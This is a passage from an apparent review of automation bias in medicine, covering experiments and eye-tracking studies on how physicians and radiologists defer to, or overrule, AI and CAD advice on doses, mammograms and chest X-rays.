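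In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The nurse persuaded the other two, both junior physicians, to accept an unsafe recommendation they had intended to stop.

#### Where they looked

Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues report an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. (The main paper gives 960 and 700.) The physicians had plainly noticed something unusual.

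They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Nor did they look significantly more at the explanations, which received an average of 94 fixations each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. With only 19 physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. In any case, the explanations could hardly have exposed the problem, because the researchers had used identical ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each patient. (The physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they looked at them either.)

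Physicians can thus spend longer looking at the AI's advice without checking it against the patient's data. However, they may also check it from memory, without looking at the chart again. These physicians had examined the patient minutes earlier and could compare an extreme dose with what they remembered, which may be why they stopped most of the unsafe advice without going back to the chart. Memory might not be enough to catch a subtler error, such as a dose that is wrong only because of one laboratory result.

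Nagendran and colleagues also found no strong correlation between the number of fixations and how much the AI influenced the dose a physician chose. A physician who looks at a recommendation for a long time may be finding reasons to accept or reject it, and the fixation count is the same in both cases.

The simulation was more realistic than a written case, but in some respects easier than a real ward. The physicians faced no time pressure or competing patients, and made only one decision about each patient. They also knew that the AI had never been trialled on current patients, which may have made them more cautious. Because the errors were extreme and the physicians worked under these conditions, 83% is probably better than one should expect for less obvious mistakes on a busy night.

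### When the patients contradict the AI

In most of the experiments so far, clinicians judged the AI's advice without learning what happened to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told 223 physicians what happened to the patient after every decision. The AI gave the physicians their first impression, and the patients' recoveries contradicted it.

The physicians, recruited online, imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. Both groups in fact had the same chance of recovery, so the labels were uninformative.

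In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked. In both patient groups, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each patient group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

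| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average effectiveness rating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, they treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labeled low-sensitivity. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this would mean about five fewer recoveries.

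The physicians' choices made it harder to learn that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the treated ones with. In the second, most patients recovered whether or not the physician treated them. A physician who gave the useless drug to 23 "highly sensitive" patients would see about 16 of them recover, and each recovery would seem to confirm that the drug worked and that the AI was right. Vinas and colleagues call the result a causal illusion, a false belief that a treatment works, which forms because treatment and recovery often occur together.

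This can't fully justify the physicians' ratings in the second experiment. They left about 19 of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of those 19 recover without the drug, but they still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for that group.

Following the labels at the start was reasonable, because the AI's classification was all the physicians knew about the disease and nobody had warned them that it might be wrong. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible under uncertainty, since doctors learn to work within established classifications and to challenge them only for strong reasons. But they argue that the ratings should have reflected the recoveries. By the end of the task the physicians had evidence against the labels, so the persistent difference between the groups fits the definition of automation bias better than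 the early treatment decisions do.

As in the Pakistani trial, no group received the same errors from a human source, so the effect may not be specific to AI. It is not specific to physicians, since the team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. The overestimate of the useless drug's effectiveness may also have little to do with AI, because people make this mistake without a computer's advice. Only the difference between the two groups of patients, about 20 points in each experiment, can be attributed to the classification.

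## How does a mark on an image capture attention?

A mark on a scan can change where a reader looks as well as what the reader concludes. A radiologist who never looks at an unmarked tumour has no opinion of it to weigh against the AI's output. Psychologists study this problem with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other items. Most participants have no medical training, and they search for a letter or a cancer pasted into an image while marks point to some locations.

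At least four processes could make a reader miss an unmarked target. In attentional capture, a conspicuous mark draws her eyes and attention away from unmarked areas. She may also narrow her search mainly to the marked areas. She may stop before she has searched enough of the image. Or she may look straight at the target without recognising it. These processes can occur together, but researchers look for a different sign of each.

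| Process | What researchers look for |
|---|---|
| Attentional capture | Observers find a marked target sooner, and take longer to find a target when the mark is elsewhere |
| Narrowed search | The gaze covers less of the image, even if viewing time stays the same |
| Early quitting | Observers answer "nothing there" sooner on images without a target |
| Looking without seeing | The gaze rests on a target that the observer then reports as absent |

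Images without a target are the best test of early quitting, because the search ends only when the observer decides to give up.

### Where the eyes go

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 untrained volunteers who looked for a letter T among Ls on a grainy background. For some volunteers, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other letters. In the first experiment, the marks improved performance overall, but volunteers missed unmarked Ts more often than equivalent Ts shown without CAD. Those with CAD also looked at less of the display.

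However, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that the volunteers did not answer significantly faster. They seem to have searched a smaller area without taking less time, although the times are hard to interpret because some images had several marks. In a second experiment, the system gave information about what a letter was rather than where the target might be. Volunteers again looked at less of the display but did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets, so searching a smaller area doesn't always lead to more misses.

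A missing mark hinders detection more when targets are rare. In Drew, Guthrie and Reback's *Worse in real life* (2020), students searched similar images, of which either 50% or 10% contained a target. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports that the 30 students were substantially less likely to find a target if the software had missed it, and that the effect was greater when only 10% of images had one. Another 31 students, who saw the software's opinion of a spot only after selecting it, were no less likely to find a target when the software missed it.

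Hiding the marks prevents them from capturing attention, but it also prevents students from inferring anything from a mark's absence. Drew and colleagues suggested that people who expect the software to mark most targets may demand stronger evidence before they report an unmarked one. Such a person could see a faint T and decide not to report it, which would be an error of judgement rather than attention.

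### Giving up too soon

Moher and colleagues tested whether the reliability of the marks affects how long people search. Their 163 volunteers, nearly all recruited online, each searched 300 images for a T. Every image showed 12 letters over a pattern that imitated breast tissue, and a third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. For the other two groups, a red circle appeared on every image with a T and on half of those without one. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the circles were.

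| | No circles | Circle on the T 25% of the time | Circle on the T 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T when the circle was on it | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found the T when the circle was elsewhere | 63% (no circle) | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "absent", image with a circle | 4.4 s (no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "absent", image without a circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

Reliable circles raised the overall share of Ts that volunteers found from 63% to 78%. But when a reliable circle was in the wrong place, volunteers found only 42% of the Ts.

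Unreliable circles also attracted attention. Volunteers found a T marked with an unreliable circle in 2.4 seconds, while the group without circles took 3.3 seconds. But a misplaced unreliable circle did not make them miss more targets, so attracting attention was not enough to cause misses in this task. The volunteers apparently checked the circled letter, rejected it and went on searching.

When the circles were reliable, volunteers gave up searching about 1.2 seconds sooner than the control group on images with a circle but no T. They also gave up more than 0.8 seconds sooner on images without a circle. Most of the change therefore came from a general reluctance to keep searching, and the circle itself shortened the search by only another quarter of a second.

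Searching less was partly reasonable. When a reliable circle was on an L, the calculated chance of a T elsewhere was 20%, compared with 43% for an unreliable circle. The volunteers' average guesses were 23% and 37%, so they had a fair idea of how likely they were to find a T if they kept searching. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all images with a circle, including images where it was on the T.) Still, a more thorough search would only have taken more time.

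Calculation can't be the whole explanation. In earlier experiments by Moher, a conspicuous item that was never the target also made people stop searching sooner and miss more targets. Moher and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which telling people to ignore the marks reduced errors but did not eliminate reliance on them. Marks thus seem to draw attention partly involuntarily, while the decision to stop searching depends more on what people have learned about the marks.

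### Rare cancers and misplaced marks

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) used real mammograms with cancers pasted into them. In one experiment, 24 untrained volunteers looked for a single type of cancer in 5,000 mammograms, only 2% of which contained it. A red box served as the CAD prompt. Of the 100 cancers, 60 were inside the box, 20 outside it and 20 on mammograms with no box. The volunteers knew that the box would most likely contain the cancer if there was one.

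Volunteers who saw boxes on some mammograms missed 5.6% of the cancers inside a box, 14.8% of those outside it and 25.8% of those on mammograms with no box. Another 24 volunteers who never saw boxes had missed 10.2% of such cancers. When half of the mammograms had a cancer, volunteers with boxes missed under 3% of cancers in every condition.

Volunteers probably missed so many cancers on mammograms without a box because they had learned that a missing box made cancer less likely. By calculation, only about one in 190 mammograms without a box had a cancer, compared with one in 50 overall. Attentional capture can't explain these misses, because there was no box to capture attention. Volunteers also dismissed healthy mammograms faster without a box (0.67 seconds) than with one (0.75 seconds). The group that never saw boxes took 0.93 seconds, but this is weak evidence that volunteers with boxes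 stopped searching early, because they had far more practice.

These volunteers took longer when a box was misplaced, whereas Moher's volunteers gave up sooner when a usually reliable circle was misplaced. The results may differ because the marks were compared with different things. Here, a mammogram with a box was more likely to contain a cancer than one without, so the volunteers had reason to search it for longer.

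The results changed when another 24 volunteers had to look for any of eight masses, four of them cancerous and four benign. With cancers again on 2% of mammograms, they missed 3.0% of cancers inside a box, 24.4% of those outside a box on the same mammogram and 16.3% of those on mammograms with no box. Volunteers who never saw boxes had missed 20.0%, so a missing box no longer appeared to do harm. Volunteers with boxes also reported a mass on 47.0% of healthy mammograms with a box and 32.2% of those without one, compared with 13.1% for volunteers who never saw boxes.

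The 24.4% may be an underestimate, because volunteers reported whether there was a mass and whether it was cancerous or benign, but not where it was. A volunteer who missed the cancer but mistook the boxed tissue for a mass would still have counted as detecting a mass.

#### Marks that appear later

If a mark does harm by steering the first look, it should do less harm when it appears after that look. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared the two timings with 20 untrained volunteers, who searched mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer. They missed 29% of cancers when the marks were there from the start and 21% when the marks appeared after a first answer. The improvement came from images with a misplaced mark. Timing made no significant difference for cancers on images without a mark, and volunteers missed more of the correctly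 marked cancers when the mark came late (11% versus 6%).

This pattern fits the idea that early marks capture attention, but there is another possible explanation. Volunteers spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so they probably did not search again. Kunar thinks they may have trusted that the software had found something they had missed. If so, some of them gave the right answer because of a mark in the wrong place. But late marks should then also have produced more false alarms on healthy mammograms, and they did not produce significantly more.

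Expecting help can also make people search less of an image before any mark appears. Kunar describes an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that CAD marks would follow looked at less of the image in their first search than people who had no CAD.

### Looking without seeing

Eye tracking can show whether an observer who missed a target never looked at it or looked at it and failed to report it. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments without marks in which observers missed most rare targets because they stopped searching before looking at them. Another experiment found that rarity also increased identification errors, in which observers looked at the target but mistook it for something else.

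Trained readers can miss even large objects in this way when they are searching for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that 24 radiologists were searching for nodules, which look like small round spots. Twenty of them did not notice the gorilla, and 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

It is less clear whether marks make this kind of blindness more common. Kunar and colleagues found that volunteers were more likely to confuse cancerous and benign masses when the mass was outside the box, which may mean they examined it less thoroughly. But the researchers didn't record which spot each volunteer was judging, so some may have been classifying the tissue inside the box.

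### Film readers and older detection software

Professional readers have also missed more unmarked cancers with CAD than without it, as in the British experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. The medical magazine Patient Care reports a similar result from another study, in which doctors found 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it. For marked cancers, CAD made almost no difference (82.7% without it and 83.1% with it).

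Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. For the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on 15 difficult cancers, or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings. A possible reason is that strong readers find difficult cancers by searching thoroughly, so they miss more when CAD makes them search less, while weaker readers would have missed many of those cancers anyway. Six readers are too few to estimate the drop precisely.

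None of these results shows which process is responsible. A reader who noticed a faint shadow but dismissed it because the software didn't mark it would lower the detection rate as much as a reader who never looked there.

### An attentional account of automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. People who rely on an automated system pay less attention to the raw information that could expose its errors. This appears as complacency when they are supervising a system and as automation bias when they are using an aid to make a decision. Because the system is usually right, checking less rarely has bad consequences, so they come to check even less. A conspicuous failure can reverse the process. The account also covers cases where people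 look at contradictory information without taking it in.

This account explains the findings on omission errors well. Moher's volunteers searched less when the circles were reliable but not when they were unreliable, and Kunar's volunteers missed the most cancers of a familiar type when there was no box. It can also explain why the ten NHS readers missed more cancers with AI but wrongly recalled fewer of the healthy women it had flagged. Readers can examine a spot the AI has wrongly marked and reject it, but they have no prompt to look at a cancer it has missed.

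Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly when people had to divide their attention among several tasks. The volunteers in these search experiments had only one task, so divided attention evidently isn't necessary, though it may make the problem worse.

Commission errors are harder to explain by a lack of attention. The volunteers who reported masses on nearly half of the healthy mammograms with a box had presumably looked inside the box but wrongly trusted it. Attention to an image also can't explain errors made without one. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022), 28 radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from a hypothetical CAD system's result, its error rates and the frequency of cancer, without seeing a mammogram. Their estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points.

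The radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer even when the system's verdict was negative and they knew that it never missed a cancer. That mistake would make a reader search an unmarked mammogram more carefully, so it can't explain why readers miss unmarked cancers. The attentional account also does little to explain under-reliance, as when radiologists give too little weight to the AI's probability for a chest X-ray.

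### From students to radiologists

Psychologists justify testing volunteers by arguing that experts and novices use the same basic processes for visual search. Some evidence from trained readers supports this. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* describes an eye-tracking study of 42 readers, 17 of them experienced, who watched video reconstructions of the bowel from CT scans. CAD marks drew their attention to polyps sooner and held it longer.

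Trained readers also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists doing the screening missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists who later reviewed all 100 cases together. Other clinical studies that Kunar and colleagues cite found little or no effect of rarity, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

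The laboratory tasks differ from screening in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller. Kunar's volunteers often spent about a second on a mammogram and risked nothing by missing a cancer, both of which encourage people to stop searching early. The boxes they saw were placed at random, whereas real software marks tissue that looks suspicious and takes longer to dismiss. However, the pasted-in cancers were easy to recognise once seen. Moher and colleagues note that real software may fail most often on images that people also find difficult, which would make its errors more harmful.

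Doctors show the same effect as volunteers, though its size varies. With a misplaced reliable circle, Moher's volunteers found a third fewer targets than volunteers without circles. The doctors in the Patient Care report found a fifth fewer unmarked cancers with CAD than without it, and the NHS readers' sensitivity fell by almost half on cancers that the AI had missed. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent the loss, but these studies of doctors measured only decisions. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out that few researchers have measured how such software changes the way radiologists search.

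## What does eye tracking show when radiologists read with AI?

An eye tracker can show where radiologists looked before they reached a decision. In experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays, AI marks led radiologists to look longer at the tumours the AI had marked and sometimes to look at less of the rest of the image. But when the AI missed a cancer, radiologists' gaze changed far less than their accuracy did, so looking less is probably not the main reason they missed so many of these cancers.

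### What the tracker records

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an eye tracker, a small device in front of the screen with two infrared lights that illuminate the radiologist's eyes and a camera that captures the reflections. Software then calculates from the reflections, many times a second, where on the screen the radiologist is looking. It groups successive nearby points into fixations. The quick jumps between fixations are called saccades, and people take in very little during them.

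Researchers usually draw an outline around a known tumour, add a margin, and measure how soon the gaze enters that area and how long it stays. They also estimate how much of the image the reader covered, which requires assuming how much a person can see around the point of gaze. Sharp vision spans one or two degrees, about one or two centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, but people also notice things well outside it.

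Gaze is therefore only an indirect measure of attention. A radiologist can notice a dense spot with her peripheral vision and dismiss it without looking straight at it. She can also look straight at something without noticing it, as the gorilla experiment showed, or study a tumour closely and still mistake it for normal tissue.

Researchers classify missed tumours by how long the reader looked at them, to help infer what the reader was thinking. A miss is a search error if the gaze never landed on the tumour, a recognition error if it rested there briefly, and a decision error if it stayed longer, usually for more than half a second. Researchers assume that someone who looks at a spot for a while has probably noticed it and decided not to report it. This is plausible on average, but viewing time doesn't directly measure what the reader thought.

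Fixation length is also ambiguous, because a shorter fixation may mean that a reader is being careless or only that the image looks easy. In *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 20 readers on 60 mammograms. Fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both radiologists and an AI model, and longest on cases that were difficult for both.

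### A narrower search with better results

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without a commercial AI system. The system gave each examination a risk category, and the radiologist could click a button to display the system's marks on suspicious regions, each with a score of up to 100.

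| Average | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time until the first look at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

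The radiologists separated cancers from healthy cases better with AI. The accuracy score accounts for how suspicious they found each case, so it can detect an improvement too small to show clearly in their yes-or-no decisions.

With AI, the radiologists also looked at the cancers for a second longer, and their fixations covered about a seventh less of the breast. Coverage measures area rather than time, so they looked at fewer places but may not have spent less time outside the cancer. It also excludes peripheral vision. Even without AI, their fixations covered only a ninth of the breast, yet they found 82% of the cancers. They must have used peripheral vision to decide where to look, so they didn't necessarily ignore the areas they never fixated on.

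The radiologists looked at more of the breast before they switched on the AI's marks than afterwards. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the team's explanation that the radiologists began with their usual search while considering the AI's risk category, then turned mainly to the flagged regions once the marks were on. The AI did not bring their eyes to the cancer any sooner, possibly because the marks were not visible during that first search.

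Gommers told RSNA that a low AI score probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, whereas a high score prompted a more careful second look. Coverage could shrink with either score, as two examples in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* show. On a healthy woman's mammogram that the AI rated low risk, one radiologist's coverage fell from 12.3% without AI to 9.2% with it. On a mammogram with an invasive cancer that the AI rated very high risk, a radiologist's coverage fell from 8.5% to 6.3%, and the radiologist recalled the woman both times.

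The team also sorted the missed cancers by type of error. The radiologists missed a cancer in 165 of 900 readings without AI and 115 of 900 with it, but the rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not differ significantly. So there is no clear sign that the narrower search led radiologists to miss more cancers by never looking at them.

These figures are averages over all the cancers, however, and a narrower search does little harm when the AI marks the right places, as this one did very well. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists working with it, and wrote that they "could have had more faith in this AI". The radiologists apparently looked longer at the cancers with the AI's help but still gave its advice too little weight.

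The radiologists also lacked some of what they would have in practice, including the women's earlier mammograms. Half of the women in the experiment had cancer, whereas Wolfe puts the rate in North American screening at about 0.4%. How rare a target is can change how people search for it.

### What changes when the AI is wrong

To see what harm a narrower search might do, researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong. In the experiment with ten NHS readers, Taib and colleagues recorded gaze with and without AI. The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed, 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged, 26 cancers it had marked correctly, and six healthy women it had correctly left unflagged.

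The readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39% with AI, but their gaze changed little. They made 0.44 fixations per second on these cases with AI and 0.47 without it. Their fixations also shortened slightly in one group of cases, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

Published accounts differ on which cases drew the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie reports that they were the cancers the AI had missed. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, likewise writes that readers dwelled for less time on cases that contained cancer. But the team's own abstract and journal paper place the shorter fixations in the false-positive (FP) cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the paper's description of "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts". The readers thus fixated slightly less often when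 the AI had missed a cancer, and slightly more briefly when it had flagged a healthy woman.

The readers' fixations were briefer, and they also wrongly recalled fewer of the flagged women. They may have dismissed regions faster once they saw that the AI had given them a low score.

The median reading time was also longer for cases with four or more visible prompts (34 seconds) than for cases with none (25 seconds), according to AuntMinnie. As with the older CAD marks, the images themselves may explain some of the difference.

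### Can reduced looking explain the missed cancers?

Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" behind the missed cancers, which was that readers had narrowed their search. Taib and colleagues also interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers put less effort into searching and missed cancers as a result.

This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the readers missed 45% of the cancers they would have found unaided. Over a 25-second reading, the lower rate amounts to less than one missing fixation. If sensitivity had fallen in proportion to the fixation rate, it would have dropped from 71% to about 66%.

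A small drop in the average fixation rate could still do great harm if the missing fixation was the one that would have landed on the cancer. The rate describes the whole reading, so it can't show whether this happened. It also seems to leave out much of the looking. Fixations occurred about once every two seconds and lasted about half a second each, so they account for only a quarter of the reading time. The rest was presumably saccades, glances away from the images and pauses too short to count as fixations.

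Missing a cancer could also be the cause of a lower fixation rate rather than its result. A reader who spots a suspicious mass will usually go back to it and look for it in the other view of the same breast, while one who has overlooked or dismissed it moves on. The fixation rate could therefore fall even if the reader had searched as thoroughly as before up to that point.

#### A stricter standard for recall

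The readers may have needed stronger evidence before recalling anyone, and this may explain more of the loss. With AI, they recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed, but also fewer of the healthy women it had flagged. A stricter standard for recall would lead to both results.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. In the model, each mammogram raises some level of suspicion in the reader, who recalls the woman if that level exceeds a threshold. The levels follow a bell curve across cases.

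The readers wrongly recalled 79% of the flagged healthy women without AI and 61% with it. In the model, this drop corresponds to raising the recall threshold by 0.53 standard deviations. If the readers had raised it equally for the cancers that the AI missed, their sensitivity would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. A stricter threshold could therefore account for about 20 of the 32 percentage points of sensitivity they lost, even if they looked in the same places.

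The calculation relies on medians from two small sets of cases. The readers may have applied different thresholds to marked and unmarked images, since a low score and a missing mark can reassure them in different ways. A general reluctance to recall women would also have made them miss some of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, unless the marks made up for it. Still, the calculation shows that sensitivity can fall substantially without a large change in gaze.

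Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had six radiology residents and two medical students report on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care patients. The participants used a structured form that was blank in one session and prefilled with an AI's findings in another. The AI's findings raised the participants' agreement with an expert panel from 0.60 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the two forms.

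The AI in this experiment put no marks on the X-ray, so nothing on the image drew the readers' eyes to a particular area. With only eight readers, the team could easily have missed a moderate change. The readers did make fewer saccades over the X-ray when they had the AI's findings (97 on average, compared with 123), and they finished in 25 seconds instead of 37. The AI evidently improved their reports without leading them to search the image more thoroughly. The AI scored 0.81 on its own, so the readers must also have overruled some of its correct findings.

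### Ten readers and a fixed order

The loss of sensitivity in the NHS experiment was probably very consistent across readers, although the sample of ten was small. Taib and colleagues compared the two rounds with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each change. They reported a p-value of 0.002, which is the lowest the exact test can give with ten pairs of scores and occurs only if all ten changes go in the same direction. If the team compared one pair of scores per reader, every reader must have found fewer of these cancers with AI.

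The change in fixation rate is less certain, with a p-value of 0.03. The team examined at least two gaze measures in four kinds of case, which makes at least eight comparisons. If AI had no effect on gaze, eight independent comparisons would still have a 22% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower.

The AI round always came second. Memory and practice can't easily explain the loss of sensitivity, but readers may have been more relaxed or less willing to recall patients in the second round. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examines a decline in detection during earlier experiments with many diseased cases. It is unclear whether such a decline would carry over to a new round six weeks later.

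Order could affect gaze more easily, because people may look more briefly at images they have seen before. But familiarity should have affected gaze in all 60 cases, and the team found changes only where the AI was wrong. This is some evidence that the AI itself affected gaze. The evidence is limited because the test set included only six healthy women without a false mark, and a small change in such a small group would be hard to detect.

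The readers also had little experience with AI, despite long experience with mammograms, so their gaze may differ from that of radiologists who use such a system every day.

### A different pattern on chest X-rays

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports a pilot experiment in which three radiologists in Japan searched 180 chest X-rays for nodules and masses, first with boxes around suspicious areas and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The boxes supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen where to put them. The radiologists knew that the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and in the first round they saw the boxes from the start of each reading.

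The main analysis covered the 96 X-rays with a correctly marked nodule or mass. With the boxes, the radiologists looked at the nodule or mass 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. The earlier first look is consistent with the boxes capturing attention, and it contrasts with the mammography experiment in which radiologists had to switch on the marks.

However, the radiologists' gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs with the boxes, and they took 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray. The researchers describe this as finding the abnormality quickly and then verifying it thoroughly.

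Part of the contrast with the mammography results may come from how the teams measured coverage. The chest X-ray team counted every part of the lungs that the gaze passed over, even during a saccade. By this measure, the three radiologists' median coverage without boxes ranged from 47% to 68%. Gommers and colleagues counted only the area around fixations and found 11% coverage.

The order of the rounds could also explain much of the extra time. The radiologists had practised on only ten X-rays before the round with boxes, so they were more used to the task when they later read without them. In both this experiment and the NHS one, readers showed signs of looking less in the second round, which was the unaided round here and the AI round in the NHS experiment.

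#### Reading times by type of image

An appendix to the preprint of *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* gives median reading times for the other kinds of X-ray. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the time without boxes and the second is the time with them. (The appendix appears to have the labels for the two sessions the wrong way round, so the figures here follow the order in the main results.)

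| Type of X-ray | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule, correctly marked | 10.2 s → 14.6 s | 4.4 s → 5.2 s | 8.6 s → 13.2 s |
| Nodule, no box | 13.4 s → 21.4 s | 5.0 s → 11.7 s | 8.5 s → 22.7 s |
| Healthy, wrongly marked | 12.2 s → 21.6 s | 11.7 s → 9.3 s | 10.1 s → 20.9 s |
| Healthy, no box | 10.4 s → 17.6 s | 16.8 s → 4.1 s | 9.9 s → 18.5 s |

Radiologists 1 and 3 spent longer on every kind of X-ray in the round with boxes. Of the 12 nodules on X-rays without a box, Radiologist 1 found eight, compared with seven unaided, and Radiologist 3 found seven, compared with five, so a missing box evidently didn't make them stop early.

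Radiologist 2 responded very differently. With the boxes, Radiologist 2 read healthy X-rays that had no box in about four seconds instead of 17, and judged 98% of them correctly. But on X-rays with a nodule and no box, Radiologist 2 found only two of the 12 nodules, compared with eight unaided. Another 12 X-rays had an unmarked nodule and a box in the wrong place. By calculation, Radiologist 2 got none of these right with the boxes and eight right without them.

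Radiologist 2 spent a median of 11.7 seconds on X-rays that had a nodule but no box, almost three times as long as on healthy X-rays without a box. The radiologist's gaze also covered more of the lungs on those X-rays than in the unaided round (62% compared with 41%), so giving up too soon probably doesn't explain the missed nodules. Since neither kind of X-ray had a box, something in the image itself must have held the radiologist's attention, quite possibly the nodule. If so, the radiologist noticed a suspicious spot, examined it and decided not to report it because the supposed AI had not marked it.

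This is only tentative, because it is based on one radiologist and eight usable recordings of X-rays with an unmarked nodule. A larger experiment could test it by measuring how long readers look at nodules they fail to report.

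## What makes deference stronger or weaker, and can it be reduced?

How much clinicians defer to AI depends partly on who they are and partly on the conditions in which they decide. Hospitals and software designers can change some of those conditions, for instance by having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output. Several trials have tested such changes, but most don't show whether clinicians became better at spotting bad advice or just trusted all advice less.

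### Experience, confidence and workload

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, as the mammography and aneurysm experiments showed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging experiment, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which the difference was smaller. When wrong advice appeared before the radiologists had made their own decision, the two least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases (25 of 60 readings, by calculation) and the two most experienced in 30.0% (18 of 60). With only two people in each group, the gap could easily reflect individual habits.

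Clinicians also tend to rely on AI more when they are unsure of themselves, as the pathologists in the tumour-cell study did. AI can in turn raise their confidence without changing their decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category gave various reasons, including that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A resident who is reassured by the AI and doesn't look at the image again can't discover a mistake that both have made.

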